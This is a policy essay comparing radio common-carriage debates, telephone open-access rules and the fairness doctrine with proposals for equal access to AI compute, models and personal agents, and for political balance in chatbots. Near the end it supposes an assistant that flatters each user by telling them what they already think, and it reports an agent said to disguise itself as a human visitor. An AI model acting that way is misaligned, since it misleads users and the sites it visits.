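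In 1926 a Senate committee approved a radio bill with a common carrier clause. Under the clause, a station that let anyone speak on air as a candidate for office or discuss "any question affecting the public" could not discriminate among such speakers or censor them. Representative Ewin Davis, whose amendment later divided station power among the five zones, wanted the government to regulate stations' rates and service like those of any other public utility.

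Senator Clarence Dill, the main author of the Radio Act, had the clause removed on the Senate floor. He argued that listeners paid nothing and that stations broadcast voluntarily, so it was unwise to make them accept whatever anyone would pay to air. He also expected that somebody would demand time to answer every speaker, until a station carried nothing but argument. A station on the air 18 hours a day has 1,080 minutes to give. If 100,000 people each asked for one minute, the last of them would wait

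100,000 / 1,080 ≈ 93 days

A telephone company could serve more callers by stringing more wire, but a station had at most 24 hours of airtime a day. Later in the decade, a Mr. Huddleston proposed regulating stations as utilities, and the trade magazine Radio Broadcast compared the idea to making the President take every adult for a Fourth of July ride in his limousine.

Dill's version kept a narrow duty. A station that let one candidate speak had to offer the others the same opportunity and could not censor them. In 1934 the Senate voted to extend this duty to ballot questions, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the extension. Congress then settled the larger issue with the clause declaring that a broadcaster is not a common carrier.

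### The right to buy time

Business Executives' Move for Vietnam Peace, an antiwar group, tried to buy one-minute spots on WTOP, a Washington radio station. WTOP sold time for commercials but, like many stations, not for opinions on controversial issues. The group complained to the FCC in January 1970. In May the Democratic National Committee asked for a ruling that no broadcaster could adopt such a policy against "responsible entities". According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument, CBS defended its own refusals by arguing that wealthy partisans could crowd out balanced coverage.

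The FCC sided with the stations. A federal appeals court reversed it in 1971, reasoning that a station that sold time to advertisers could not refuse all paid opinion. In 1973 the Supreme Court restored the FCC's decision by seven votes to two. Burger gave three main reasons:

- Rich groups would buy most of the time and choose the issues, even if stations had to give their opponents free replies.
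- A station had to answer for its coverage when its license came up for renewal, but a buyer of airtime answered to nobody.
- The FCC would have to decide, case by case, who had been on the air enough.

Burger conceded that editors abuse their power, but wrote that "editing is what editors are for."

Justice William Brennan dissented and read the common carrier clause more narrowly. He thought Congress meant only that stations did not have to give up all their time, so the FCC could still make them sell a limited amount. He also doubted that stations would air unpopular views on their own, because controversy annoys customers. He observed that the majority could not name one station that had lost its license for failing to cover both sides of an issue.

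Burger correctly argued that a right to buy time would favor people with money. But his second reason assumed that license renewal was a real test, and the FCC was then taking away about one license for every 400 renewals. The Court's decision let station owners alone decide who could use their airtime. Outsiders therefore depended on having many independent owners to approach, and they lost more when Congress removed the radio ownership caps in 1996 than they would have with a right to buy time.

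Access duties did work for a small and well-defined group. Since 1972 stations have had to sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office. When the networks refused to sell President Carter's campaign a half hour in late 1979, the FCC ruled against them, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1981. A wider duty on cable television failed. In 1984 Congress made larger cable systems set aside 10 to 15 percent of their channels for lease to outside programmers, but it let the cable companies set the price, and few programmers leased any. In 1992 Congress told the FCC to cap the price, but leased channels stayed rare.

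### Opening the telephone network

Telephone companies had to carry every caller, but for decades they did not have to let rivals use their networks. AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85 percent of local service and forbade customers to attach another company's equipment to its lines. In 1968 the FCC ended that ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone. Standard plugs and jacks followed. Lawrence, writing as policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence credits the change with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem.

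The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went much further, because it tried to create competition in local telephone service itself. It required the established local companies to do four things:

- connect with a competitor's network at any technically feasible point, so that customers of each could call the other
- rent out parts of their own networks, such as the wire into a customer's home, at prices based on cost
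- sell their services to competitors at a wholesale discount, for resale
- let customers keep their telephone numbers when they switched companies

Interconnection matters because people want the network that reaches everyone else. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that without interconnection, the largest company could use its size to take over the whole market. In return for opening their networks, the regional Bell companies, which AT&T had given up in 1984, could sell long-distance service to their own customers.

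Competitors' share of the country's telephone lines rose from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to about 18 percent at the end of 2004, by the FCC's count. They owned the wire to the customer on only about a quarter of those lines. They rented or resold the rest, and an example shows why. Suppose a competitor charges $40 a month and spends $10 on billing and marketing. Building its own network would cost $28 per customer, and regulators set the rent at $18:

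- If it rents, it earns 40 − 10 − 18 = $12.
- If it builds, it earns 40 − 10 − 28 = $2.

A company that rents access to a network depends on the regulator for its whole business. If the access rule lapses and the rent rises to $35, the company loses $5 on every customer and has no network of its own to fall back on.

In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's main rules requiring local phone companies to rent parts of their networks to competitors. The FCC then stopped requiring them to rent out their switches, the machines that route calls. AT&T, by then a long-distance company that rented local lines, stopped seeking new household customers. SBC, one of the seven regional Bell companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Four of the seven are now part of AT&T, and two are part of Verizon.

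Former FCC chairman Wheeler looked back on the Act in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) and concluded that "scale won". In his account, finance and technology favored companies big enough to bundle services and to pay for one business with the profits of another. The established companies sold voice, video, broadband and mobile service together, and customers found the bundle hard to leave. The courts and the FCC also helped the large companies by withdrawing the rental rules before most competitors had built anything.

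The duties that lasted were narrow. Phone companies must still let customers keep their numbers when they switch carriers, plug in any approved telephone and call people on other networks. The duty to rent facilities to rivals at a regulated price proved much more fragile, and Lawrence credits the industry's upgrades to competition among companies with their own networks, not to shared facilities.

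### Equal access to compute and models

Wheeler draws a two-step plan for AI from this history. The first step is rules, made in advance, that would open essential inputs to everyone on fair and equal terms. He lists computing power, access to models, the ability to move between services, and distribution, including the default settings that steer people to one company's products. The second step is oversight of what AI does, through safety audits, consumer protection, civil rights law and antitrust suits. An independent agency would run both steps.

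He insists on this order because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But inspectors and customers need different kinds of access. The *FRONTIER Act* would have independent verifiers inspect the largest developers without requiring those developers to open their models to customers, so oversight could begin before a market opened. Requiring developers to open access is easier to justify as a limit on private power than as a step toward oversight. Wheeler expects developers to move into applications as models become interchangeable, and to lock in customers as the telephone companies did with bundles.

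Narechania and Sitaraman work out what equal access would mean at each layer. The table lists their proposals and Wheeler's on distribution, along with the most similar telephone rule and a likely way around each proposal.

| Layer | What the owner would have to do | Telephone counterpart | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serve customers equally while chips are scarce | Connecting every caller | Give favored buyers earlier delivery |
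| Cloud | Accept all comers at uniform, published prices | Posted rates | Reserve capacity for its own models first |
| Models | Open them to application developers on equal terms, perhaps through a common interface | The standard jack | Keep the best model for internal use |
| Distribution | Stop favoring its own products in defaults and bundles | Letting customers attach any telephone | Make rivals' products slower or harder to install |

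They regard published, equal prices as essential, since an owner could otherwise keep rivals out by charging too much, as the cable companies did. They also consider access rules harder to enforce than a ban on owning both a cloud company and an AI developer, because regulators have to audit daily conduct or wait for complaints, and a customer may be afraid to report the company it depends on. But they would combine the two, because a cloud company with no models of its own could still favor some customers over others.

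One of the arguments against common carriage for radio is weaker here. A model can answer millions of customers at once, so serving one does not silence another as long as there are enough chips. When chips run short, though, "equal" needs a definition. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips available, and three developers ask for 80,000, 80,000 and 40,000. Cutting every request in half gives the smallest developer 20,000. If it exaggerates and asks for 120,000 instead, the requests total 280,000 and it gets

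120,000 × 100,000 / 280,000 ≈ 43,000

An auction would prevent exaggeration but favor the richest developers. Any other method would require officials to decide how much compute each developer deserves, the kind of decision Dill feared in radio.

### Personal agents

Access is becoming a practical issue fastest in personal agents, AI systems that read a person's email, make bookings and buy things for them. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report by the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, warns that agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. George Colville, who worked on the report, argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) that one agent could replace dozens of apps and websites. The company that owns it could then charge merchants high commissions, steer users toward paying partners, and decide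 which news they see. Colville thinks competition would restrain such abuses if users could change agents easily. But the largest companies can connect their agents to products people already depend on, and he counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

The market is already concentrated by one measure. France's competition authority studied AI agents in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that those three companies control more than 84 percent of the sector. Even if they split 84 percent equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least

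3 × 28² = 2,352

A personal agent needs access to the user's phone and to the websites where it does its errands. To open up phones, the European Commission ordered Google on July 16, 2026, to give rival AI services the same access to Android features that its own services get. The order covers 11 features, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026). It rests on the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* notes that the law covers cloud services but not AI models themselves, and considers this sufficient for now. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, however, warns that the rules were written without AI in mind and may soon be out of date.

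Access to websites is still in dispute. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops on Amazon for users, so they never see Amazon's advertisements. Amazon says that Comet disguises itself as a human visitor and endangers customers' data. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, also from the Open Markets Institute, points out that Amazon has its own shopping agent and reserves "sole discretion" to refuse even agents that identify themselves. FitzGerald would require large platforms to admit all agents on equal terms, as telephone companies had to admit competitors, and would later apply the same rules to the agents' owners.

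This duty resembles the Carterfone decision more than the rental rules of 1996. Google would have to open an interface, not rent out part of its network at a regulated price, so the duty has a better chance of lasting. The case for making Amazon admit agents is weaker than the case against Bell, because shoppers have other stores and telephone users had no other line. Access also does not settle whose interests an agent serves. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an earlier Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, argues that agents should either work for their users or make clear that they work for a company.

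### Whether open access spreads danger

A duty to serve everyone would include people who want to use a model to attack a hospital's network or make a weapon. Wheeler addresses this problem briefly, by making access subject to national security and safety protections. Common carriage allows such conditions. American railroads must carry chlorine, a poisonous gas, because they are common carriers, but they carry it in tank cars that meet federal safety rules.

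To make access safer, the duty should cover using a model on the developer's servers but not receiving its weights, which nobody can recall once they are shared. It should also let developers treat customers differently. For example, a developer might offer a model that is good at breaking into computers only to verified security teams, as long as a small team could qualify on the same terms as the developer's business partners.

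Lawrence finds encouragement in telephone history. The three large mobile carriers answer thousands of law enforcement requests a day, so a network with many companies and many points of access can still be policed. But police usually use telephone records after a crime, and a telephone company only carries what callers say, whereas a model produces the instructions itself. Screening has to happen earlier, and it will miss some people. Suppose a model has a million customers and one in 10,000 would misuse it. Checks that stop 95 percent of them still let through

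1,000,000 / 10,000 × 0.05 = 5

Equal access suits AI capabilities whose worst single misuse would do limited harm. The conditions on access have to tighten as that potential harm grows, because five more thieves may be tolerable but five people with help making a pathogen would not be.

Owners can also use safety conditions as an excuse to keep out rivals. Bell told the FCC that outside equipment would harm telephone service, and the FCC accepted this argument even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. After the Carterfone ruling, Bell still made customers rent a protective device from it before they could attach other equipment. In the mid-1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with published technical standards, and any manufacturer whose product met them could sell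 it. Bell's safety concern was partly real, since a faulty device can put dangerous voltage on a line, but Bell no longer decided whether its competitors' equipment was safe.

FitzGerald proposes something similar for agents, with a neutral body to set security standards. Bologa adds that regulators must be willing to accept security objections as well as reject them, and should examine the safeguards an owner applies to its own assistant. If Google's assistant can read a user's email under weaker protections than Google demands of a rival, Google's security objection is probably a pretext. Screening a model's customers is harder than testing a telephone, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same questions. A refused customer would need a quick appeal to someone other than the developer.

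The conflict is sharpest when a developer has not released its best model. Equal access to the models on sale doesn't remove the advantage a company gets from a model it keeps for itself, so Cotra wants developers to sell any model they use internally. But a new model is most dangerous before anyone has tested it thoroughly. If the rule let the developer delay sales until the model passed a safety review, the company would be the only user during the review and would have a reason to prolong it. Barring internal use until the review ended would remove that reason, but it would also slow the company's own research, including its safety work.

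## The fairness doctrine and rules on political balance

Unlike an access duty, which lets outsiders speak on a medium someone else owns, the fairness doctrine left station owners in charge but required them to present more than one side of public controversies. The FCC announced it in 1949 and abolished it in 1987, arguing that it discouraged the discussion it was meant to encourage. Radio programming changed a great deal over the next few years, which allows a partial test of that claim.

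### What stations had to do

The FCC had first tried the opposite policy. In 1941, after reviewing the editorials of a conservative Boston station, it told broadcasters not to editorialize at all. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, note that the ban sheltered President Roosevelt's New Deal from criticism on the air. In 1949 the FCC reversed itself and gave every station two duties:

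1. to spend a reasonable share of its time on controversial issues that mattered to its community
2. to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to be heard

The FCC judged balance over a station's programming as a whole, so a station could air a one-sided program if it presented other views at another time. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format, and no particular person had a right to appear. In the 1960s the FCC added two stricter rules, on personal attacks and political editorials, that gave specific people a right to reply. Hedblom sets out the terms of both rules in *Returning Fairness to the Broadcast Media*.

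| Rule | What triggered it | What the station owed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | Holding a license, and airing one side of a controversial issue | Some coverage of such issues, and a chance for contrasting views | The FCC abolished it in 1987 |
| Personal attack rule | An attack on someone's honesty or character during discussion of a controversial issue, outside news programs | Notice, a transcript and time to reply | A court ordered its repeal in 2000 |
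| Political editorial rule | Endorsing a candidate | Time for the candidate's opponents | A court ordered its repeal in 2000 |
| Equal time rule | Letting one candidate use the station | The same opportunity for every rival for that office | Still in force |

The equal time rule is the narrow duty that Senator Dill kept when he removed common carriage from the 1927 radio bill. It is a statute, so the FCC cannot repeal it, and it covers candidates instead of issues. A station that gives one of nine candidates a free half hour owes the other eight

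8 × 30 = 240 minutes

In 1959 the FCC decided that news film of Chicago's mayor entitled Lar Daly, a fringe candidate, to airtime under the equal-time rule. Within months, Congress exempted newscasts, news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events from the rule.

### The motorcyclists' complaint

The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine rather than monitoring stations. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) follows one complaint from beginning to end. On September 22, 1979, the CBS program *30 Minutes* ran a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety that showed riders with severe brain injuries and an engineer who called anyone riding without a helmet a fool. Abate, a motorcyclists' organization, thought the report had treated opponents of compulsory helmets unfairly, and one of its officers, Ed Armstrong, asked CBS for time to answer.

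- In the fall CBS replied that the report was accurate, and passed the letter to a program that aired viewers' mail.
- On January 31, 1980, Abate complained to the FCC. It later sent news clippings, a transcript and copies of testimony to legislators.
- In July CBS offered to tape a 45-second response that it might or might not use. Armstrong wanted at least 90 seconds and refused.
- On September 17, almost a year after the broadcast, the FCC asked CBS to answer the complaint. The network's lawyers argued that helmets were only part of the larger issue of safety, that they were not controversial enough to count, and that the report had included both sides anyway.
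- On April 13, 1981, the FCC ruled for CBS. It had counted 30 seconds in favor of helmets and 15 seconds against, and it could not say that the network had acted unreasonably.

The FCC timed each side with a stopwatch to avoid acting as an editor. But somebody still had to decide which seconds were for helmets and which were against, and the count left out the injured riders, who were probably more persuasive than anything the engineer said.

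Abate got much further than most people who complained. In fiscal year 1980 the FCC received 10,301 fairness complaints and inquiries. It asked a station to respond in 28 cases and ruled against the station in 6, or about one in 1,700. That rate is a little misleading because 80 to 90 percent of the total were telephone calls. Among the 1,000 to 2,000 letters, the rate was between one in 170 and one in 340. "Of course we make it tough," said Milton Gross, the official in charge. The FCC answered many of the letters with a five-page form that demanded, among other things, evidence that the station had not covered the other side at any other time.

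In 1981 the FCC ruled against stations only three times, each time for failing to identify a sponsor. A television station in Bakersfield, California, for example, had shown a film favoring nuclear power as a "special report" without telling viewers that Mobil Oil had paid for it. It was much easier for the FCC to determine who had paid for a program than whether the program was fair.

The doctrine worked best when a vote was approaching and one side had far more airtime than the other. In the spring of 1980, the San Francisco station KKHI aired 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently none against it. Opponents complained, and the FCC gave the station four days to reply, then rejected its answer as too vague. By the end of May the station had given the opponents 42 free spots.

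A station that lost a fairness complaint usually received a letter of admonition or had to explain how it would correct the imbalance. The FCC never revoked a license solely for breaking the doctrine. It came closest with WXUR, a right-wing religious station in Media, Pennsylvania, which lost its license in the early 1970s partly on fairness grounds.

### Red Lion and the Miami Herald

The Supreme Court considered the doctrine in a case about a personal attack. In November 1964, station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis accused the journalist Fred Cook of having worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and of writing a book to "smear and destroy" Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook, with help from the Democratic National Committee, demanded free time to reply. The station's owner offered to sell him time at the rate Hargis had paid,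 $7.50 for 15 minutes.

In 1969 the Court ruled for Cook and the FCC, 8 to 0. Justice Byron White wrote that the rights of viewers and listeners, not those of broadcasters, were paramount. Much of his argument depended on the scarcity of frequencies. Broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversy so as not to have to give anyone free airtime. White wrote that this would be serious but was speculative, and that the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

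Five years later the Court considered nearly the same duty for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972, and the *Miami Herald* published editorials against him. A 1913 state law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply as prominent as the attack. The *Herald* refused to print one, and the Court unanimously struck down the law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974).

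Chief Justice Burger accepted much of the factual case for a right of reply, describing how ownership had become concentrated, how many cities had only one newspaper, and how expensive it had become to start another. But he reasoned that a forced reply took up space and cost money, so an editor might avoid controversy to be safe. Even if a reply cost nothing, the law would still let government make editorial decisions. Burger did not mention *Red Lion*.

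*Red Lion* and *Tornillo* are hard to reconcile if the aim is to limit concentrated control. In 1974 a typical American city had several broadcast stations and one newspaper publisher, yet the Supreme Court allowed a duty of balance for broadcasters and forbade it for newspapers. The legal difference was that broadcasters were licensed. An AI developer has no license and may face few rivals, so its position is closer to that of the *Miami Herald* than to that of WGCB, the radio station in *Red Lion*.

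### The 1985 report and the end of the doctrine

President Reagan's appointees to the FCC opened an inquiry in 1984 into whether the doctrine was constitutional and whether it chilled speech. Their report the next year concluded that it no longer served the public interest. The commissioners reasoned that a station could meet its duty to cover controversial issues with a small amount of programming, while each additional controversial program risked a demand for airtime from people with opposing views. They argued that this gave stations a reason to broadcast as little controversy as the doctrine allowed.

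WGCB's prices show how the incentive worked. Suppose one program in three brought a successful demand for a free reply of equal length. A quarter hour of politics would then earn the station, on average,

$7.50 − $7.50/3 = $5.00

while a quarter hour of music would still earn $7.50. Any lawyer's bill came on top of that.

The best evidence in the report concerned a California referendum on recycling bottles. When supporters learned that the beverage industry was about to advertise against it, they wired 500 stations to demand twice as much free time from any station that ran the ads. Two-thirds of the stations refused the ads. The FCC's complaint statistics leave out this kind of pressure because the stations gave in before anyone complained. Much of the other evidence was testimony from broadcasters, including the CBS anchorman Dan Rather, who recalled that reporters at a Houston radio station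 used to worry about what the FCC would think of a story, while reporters at the newspaper that owned the station did not.

The FCC kept enforcing the doctrine after the report because it thought Congress might have written it into law in 1959. In 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had not. The FCC had also ruled against WTVH in Syracuse, New York, which had run ads in favor of a nuclear power plant. In January 1987 the same court, reviewing that ruling, told the FCC to consider whether the doctrine was constitutional.

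Congress tried to save the doctrine by writing it into law. Its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Rifle Association, the AFL-CIO, the conservative Eagle Forum, General Motors and Mobil Oil. The House passed the bill by 302 to 102 and the Senate by 59 to 31. Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. With 90 senators voting, an override would have needed 60 votes, one more than the bill had received. On August 4, the FCC decided the Syracuse case for the station and abolished the doctrine. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 as a reasonable policy judgment, without deciding the constitutional question.

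### Radio before and after 1987

To test the claim that the doctrine had silenced speech, Hazlett and Sosa counted the formats that radio stations reported to an industry yearbook from 1975 to 1995. They grouped news, talk and public affairs as informational programming.

| Informational share of formats | 1975 | 1987 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 4.29% | 6.71% | 27.60% |
| FM | 4.64% | not given | 7.39% |

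The AM share rose by 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before the repeal and by 20.9 points in the eight years after it. Statistical tests showed a significant break around 1987, but little effect from the FCC's 1981 decision to stop expecting AM stations to give 8 percent of their time to non-entertainment programming. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had kept controversial programs off the air.

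The main rival explanation for the growth of AM talk radio is competition from FM, which sounds better. Listeners who wanted music moved to FM, which passed AM in total listening in 1979. AM stations needed programming that didn't depend on sound quality, and talk was the obvious choice. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM had an advantage in talk, but argue that repeal allowed stations to use it. The timing supports them, since talk barely grew in the eight years after FM took the lead.

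However, the repeal also applied to FM, where the informational share rose by less than 3 points in twenty years. If fear of complaints had been the main reason stations avoided talk, FM should have changed more. The repeal probably mattered most to stations that were already looking for something to replace music.

At about the same time, satellites made it cheap to send one program to hundreds of stations, and toll-free numbers let listeners call a national show. Rush Limbaugh's program went national in August 1988, a year after the repeal. A station that carried three hours a day of one host's opinions would have been an easy target for complaints under the doctrine, so the repeal and the new technology partly overlap as explanations. The yearbook also began listing news/talk as a separate format in 1990, which may have changed how some stations described themselves.

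The personal attack rule poses a further difficulty. It burdened heated talk most directly and remained in effect until 2000, yet talk radio on AM grew more than fourfold while it was in place. Either stations had stopped taking the rule seriously or it had never deterred them much.

Television does not show the same growth. The Los Angeles Times' *American TV stations were supposedly being freed* (1989) reported a study by the public-interest group Essential Information, which found that commercial stations gave 51 percent less time to issue-oriented public affairs in 1988 than in 1979. That comparison can't isolate the fairness doctrine's effect either, because in 1984 the FCC also dropped its guidelines on how much informational programming television stations should carry.

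The fairness doctrine probably discouraged stations from building a schedule around one side's opinions and from selling ads that might lead to demands for free airtime. The evidence that it reduced political discussion in general is much weaker. A count of formats also cannot show whether listeners heard more than one side, because ten stations carrying the same host add as much to the share of stations with informational formats as ten stations with different hosts.

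### The defenders' case

Jerome Barron, the law professor who did most to develop the argument for media access, began with the idea that private owners can suppress speech as effectively as a government can. Magarian, in *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, explains that Barron read the First Amendment as protecting public debate, not only the owners of media outlets. Barron thought courts should enforce a right of access, and he regarded the fairness doctrine as a clumsy but useful step in that direction. Hedblom argues that wealthy and well-organized people can find other ways to be heard, so ending broadcasters' duty to seek out other views hurts people without money or connections most.

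Cigarette advertising is the best example for defenders of the fairness doctrine. In 1967 the FCC ruled, on a complaint by the lawyer John Banzhaf, that stations that ran cigarette commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations broadcast antismoking messages free for about three years, and cigarette consumption per adult fell in each of those years. Congress banned the commercials from January 1971, which ended the stations' obligation to present the case against smoking, and consumption rose again for a few years. Health warnings and taxes also affected smoking, so the messages don't explain the whole decline, but few other applications of the doctrine had a measurable effect.

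Some broadcasters liked the doctrine. Rowan quotes a former congressman who recalled a television manager saying of the rules, "We like it." A station that kept a careful record of balanced coverage had a good defense when a rival challenged its license. Rowan adds that a station could also stay out of trouble by avoiding controversy, hiring a docile news staff and refusing ads about public issues. This supports the critics' view that the doctrine encouraged blandness, but it also means that a rule against bias can protect an established owner.

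Magarian, who would like some version of the doctrine to return, accepts several of the critics' objections. He proposes involving Congress and the courts more closely, so that officials cannot manipulate enforcement, and aiming the rules at owners and advertisers who interfere with journalists rather than at journalists.

### Equal time and The View

The equal time rule survived and became contested again in January 2026, when the FCC told broadcasters that they could not assume their talk shows counted as exempt news programs. According to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to 'Chill Critical Protected Speech'*, the host Stephen Colbert then said that CBS had told him not to air an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. CBS denied it. The interview went on YouTube, where the rule does not apply, and more than 9.4 million people watched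 it.

In February the FCC began investigating ABC's daytime program *The View* over its own interview with Talarico. ABC relied on a 2002 letter from FCC staff that treated the show as an exempt news interview program. The agency nevertheless directed ABC to ask for a new ruling, and ABC did so in May under protest. In a public notice, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on whether the show chooses its guests for their newsworthiness or to help particular candidates, and on whether the equal time statute is constitutional.

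In its July answer, ABC accused the FCC of selective enforcement, saying the agency was pursuing *The View* while ignoring conservative talk radio (Shepardson, 2026, *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting 'The View'*). By then the public had sent in more than 77,000 comments, most of them supporting ABC, according to the network (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). The FCC had not ruled by early December.

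Outside groups disagree about how far to go. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) asked the FCC to keep reading the news exemption broadly. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* that the whole statute is unconstitutional because it depends on what a broadcast contains, and that it rests on a mistaken idea of scarcity. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had wanted Congress to save the fairness doctrine in 1987, joined The Future of Free Speech (2026) and two other groups in raising constitutional objections.

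The case provides newer evidence of a chilling effect than the 1985 report does. *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reports that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February, although the FCC had not found any violation. The cutback also fits the pattern of 1980, when few stations lost a case but many preferred to avoid one. On November 25, in a separate dispute, a federal judge blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses (PBS News, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026).

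### The federal order on neutral AI

The closest thing to a fairness doctrine for AI in the United States is a rule for federal purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

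The order lets vendors comply by disclosing information such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and test results. The White House budget office's guidance that December also relied mainly on documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. These requirements are more modest than the order's title suggests. But the order's chief example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no comparable example from the right. A developer that wanted to keep its contracts would therefore have reason to worry more about a left-wing slant than a right-wing one.

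Courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A government that wants a neutral research assistant for its staff may order one, just as it may specify the contents of a training manual. It has much less power to use the contract to control what the vendor says to everyone else. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer may prefer to change the one it sells to the public. The government's order could then affect private users even though no law requires the change.

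A duty of balance that applied to every model would be open to challenge under *Tornillo*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies choose what to show, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Developers who write detailed rules for how a model should discuss abortion or immigration can argue that they are making similar editorial choices. The argument is untested. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts eventually decide that it is not speech, officials could regulate political answers far more easily, and a government that wanted chatbots to praise it would no longer face the main legal barrier.

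### How developers test for balance

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the fall of 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions of each topic that ranged from neutral to heavily loaded from the left or right. It scored the answers for five faults, which included giving the model's own political opinions, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. ChatGPT was then receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day, so even that small share could amount to

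2,500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 250,000 answers a day

Anthropic tested models with pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay on why the Democrats' health policy is better and one for an essay on why the Republicans' is. A model passed if it put equal effort into both. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and used one of its own models as the judge. Its two Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

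A mirrored test improves on the FCC's stopwatch because the judge compares the quality of the answers as well as their length. It is also much faster than the complaint process. An inspector can run 1,350 pairs of prompts through a model in an afternoon, while Abate waited 19 months for a ruling on one report.

A stricter regime would have to deal with weaknesses in these tests. A model that refuses every political question treats both sides alike, which is why Anthropic counted refusals separately. The tests also measure equal effort without regard to accuracy, so if one of two mirrored requests asks for a false claim, equally persuasive answers to both would be balanced but misleading. A company that tests its own model on its own list of topics also controls what the test can find. An outside group could at least rerun Anthropic's test, because the company published the questions and the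 method.

### Balance in private answers

The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole, which made sense because anyone who kept the radio on could hear both sides. An AI assistant has no common program. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a tax bill, half of them for it and half against, and compare two ways it could answer:

- It tells each person what that person already thinks. Across all its answers, support and criticism come out exactly equal, but nobody hears the other side.
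- It gives each person the main arguments on both sides. Support and criticism are again equal, and everyone hears both.

A regulator who added up the answers, as the FCC added up seconds of airtime, could not tell these apart. Mirrored requests might also miss the first assistant if it changes its tone only after learning a user's opinions over months of conversation, so the test would have to imitate users with that kind of history.

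Requiring both sides in every answer also causes problems. A user may want help writing a campaign speech, and the July 2025 order sensibly allows a model to be partisan on request. Many questions don't have two sides, and people disagree about how many sides other questions have. In Abate's case, CBS's lawyers denied that helmets were a controversial issue.

The complaint system would also lose its main source of evidence. The FCC could rely on listeners because broadcasts were public, though it still required them to show that a station had neglected the opposing side in its other programming. A chatbot user sees only the answers to their own questions. Detecting a pattern of imbalance would require either the developer's records, which would create privacy risks, or testers who pose as many kinds of users.

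### Control and its use

A duty of balance limits how owners use their control but lets them keep it. If three networks divide the audience equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,333 with or without the fairness doctrine. The FCC order that led RCA to sell the Blue Network created a new owner that remained after the FCC's interest faded, whereas the fairness doctrine's protection ended as soon as the commissioners voted to abolish it.

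The duty also shifts some control to whoever defines balance. If five AI assistants with different outlooks each had a fifth of the users, and the government required all five to be neutral by its own definition, they would start giving similar answers on disputed questions. The number of companies would not change, but on those questions the country would be closer to having one assistant. An administration could then change the answers of all five by changing the definition.

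The best argument for a duty of balance is that it would protect people who use only one assistant. They do not benefit from the four others, and most would not know if theirs had a slant. A duty that worked would make it harder for an owner to shift an election in the way Prat described, even if the owner's share of attention stayed the same. The duty becomes more important as the number of assistants falls, but letting one official define neutrality also becomes more dangerous.

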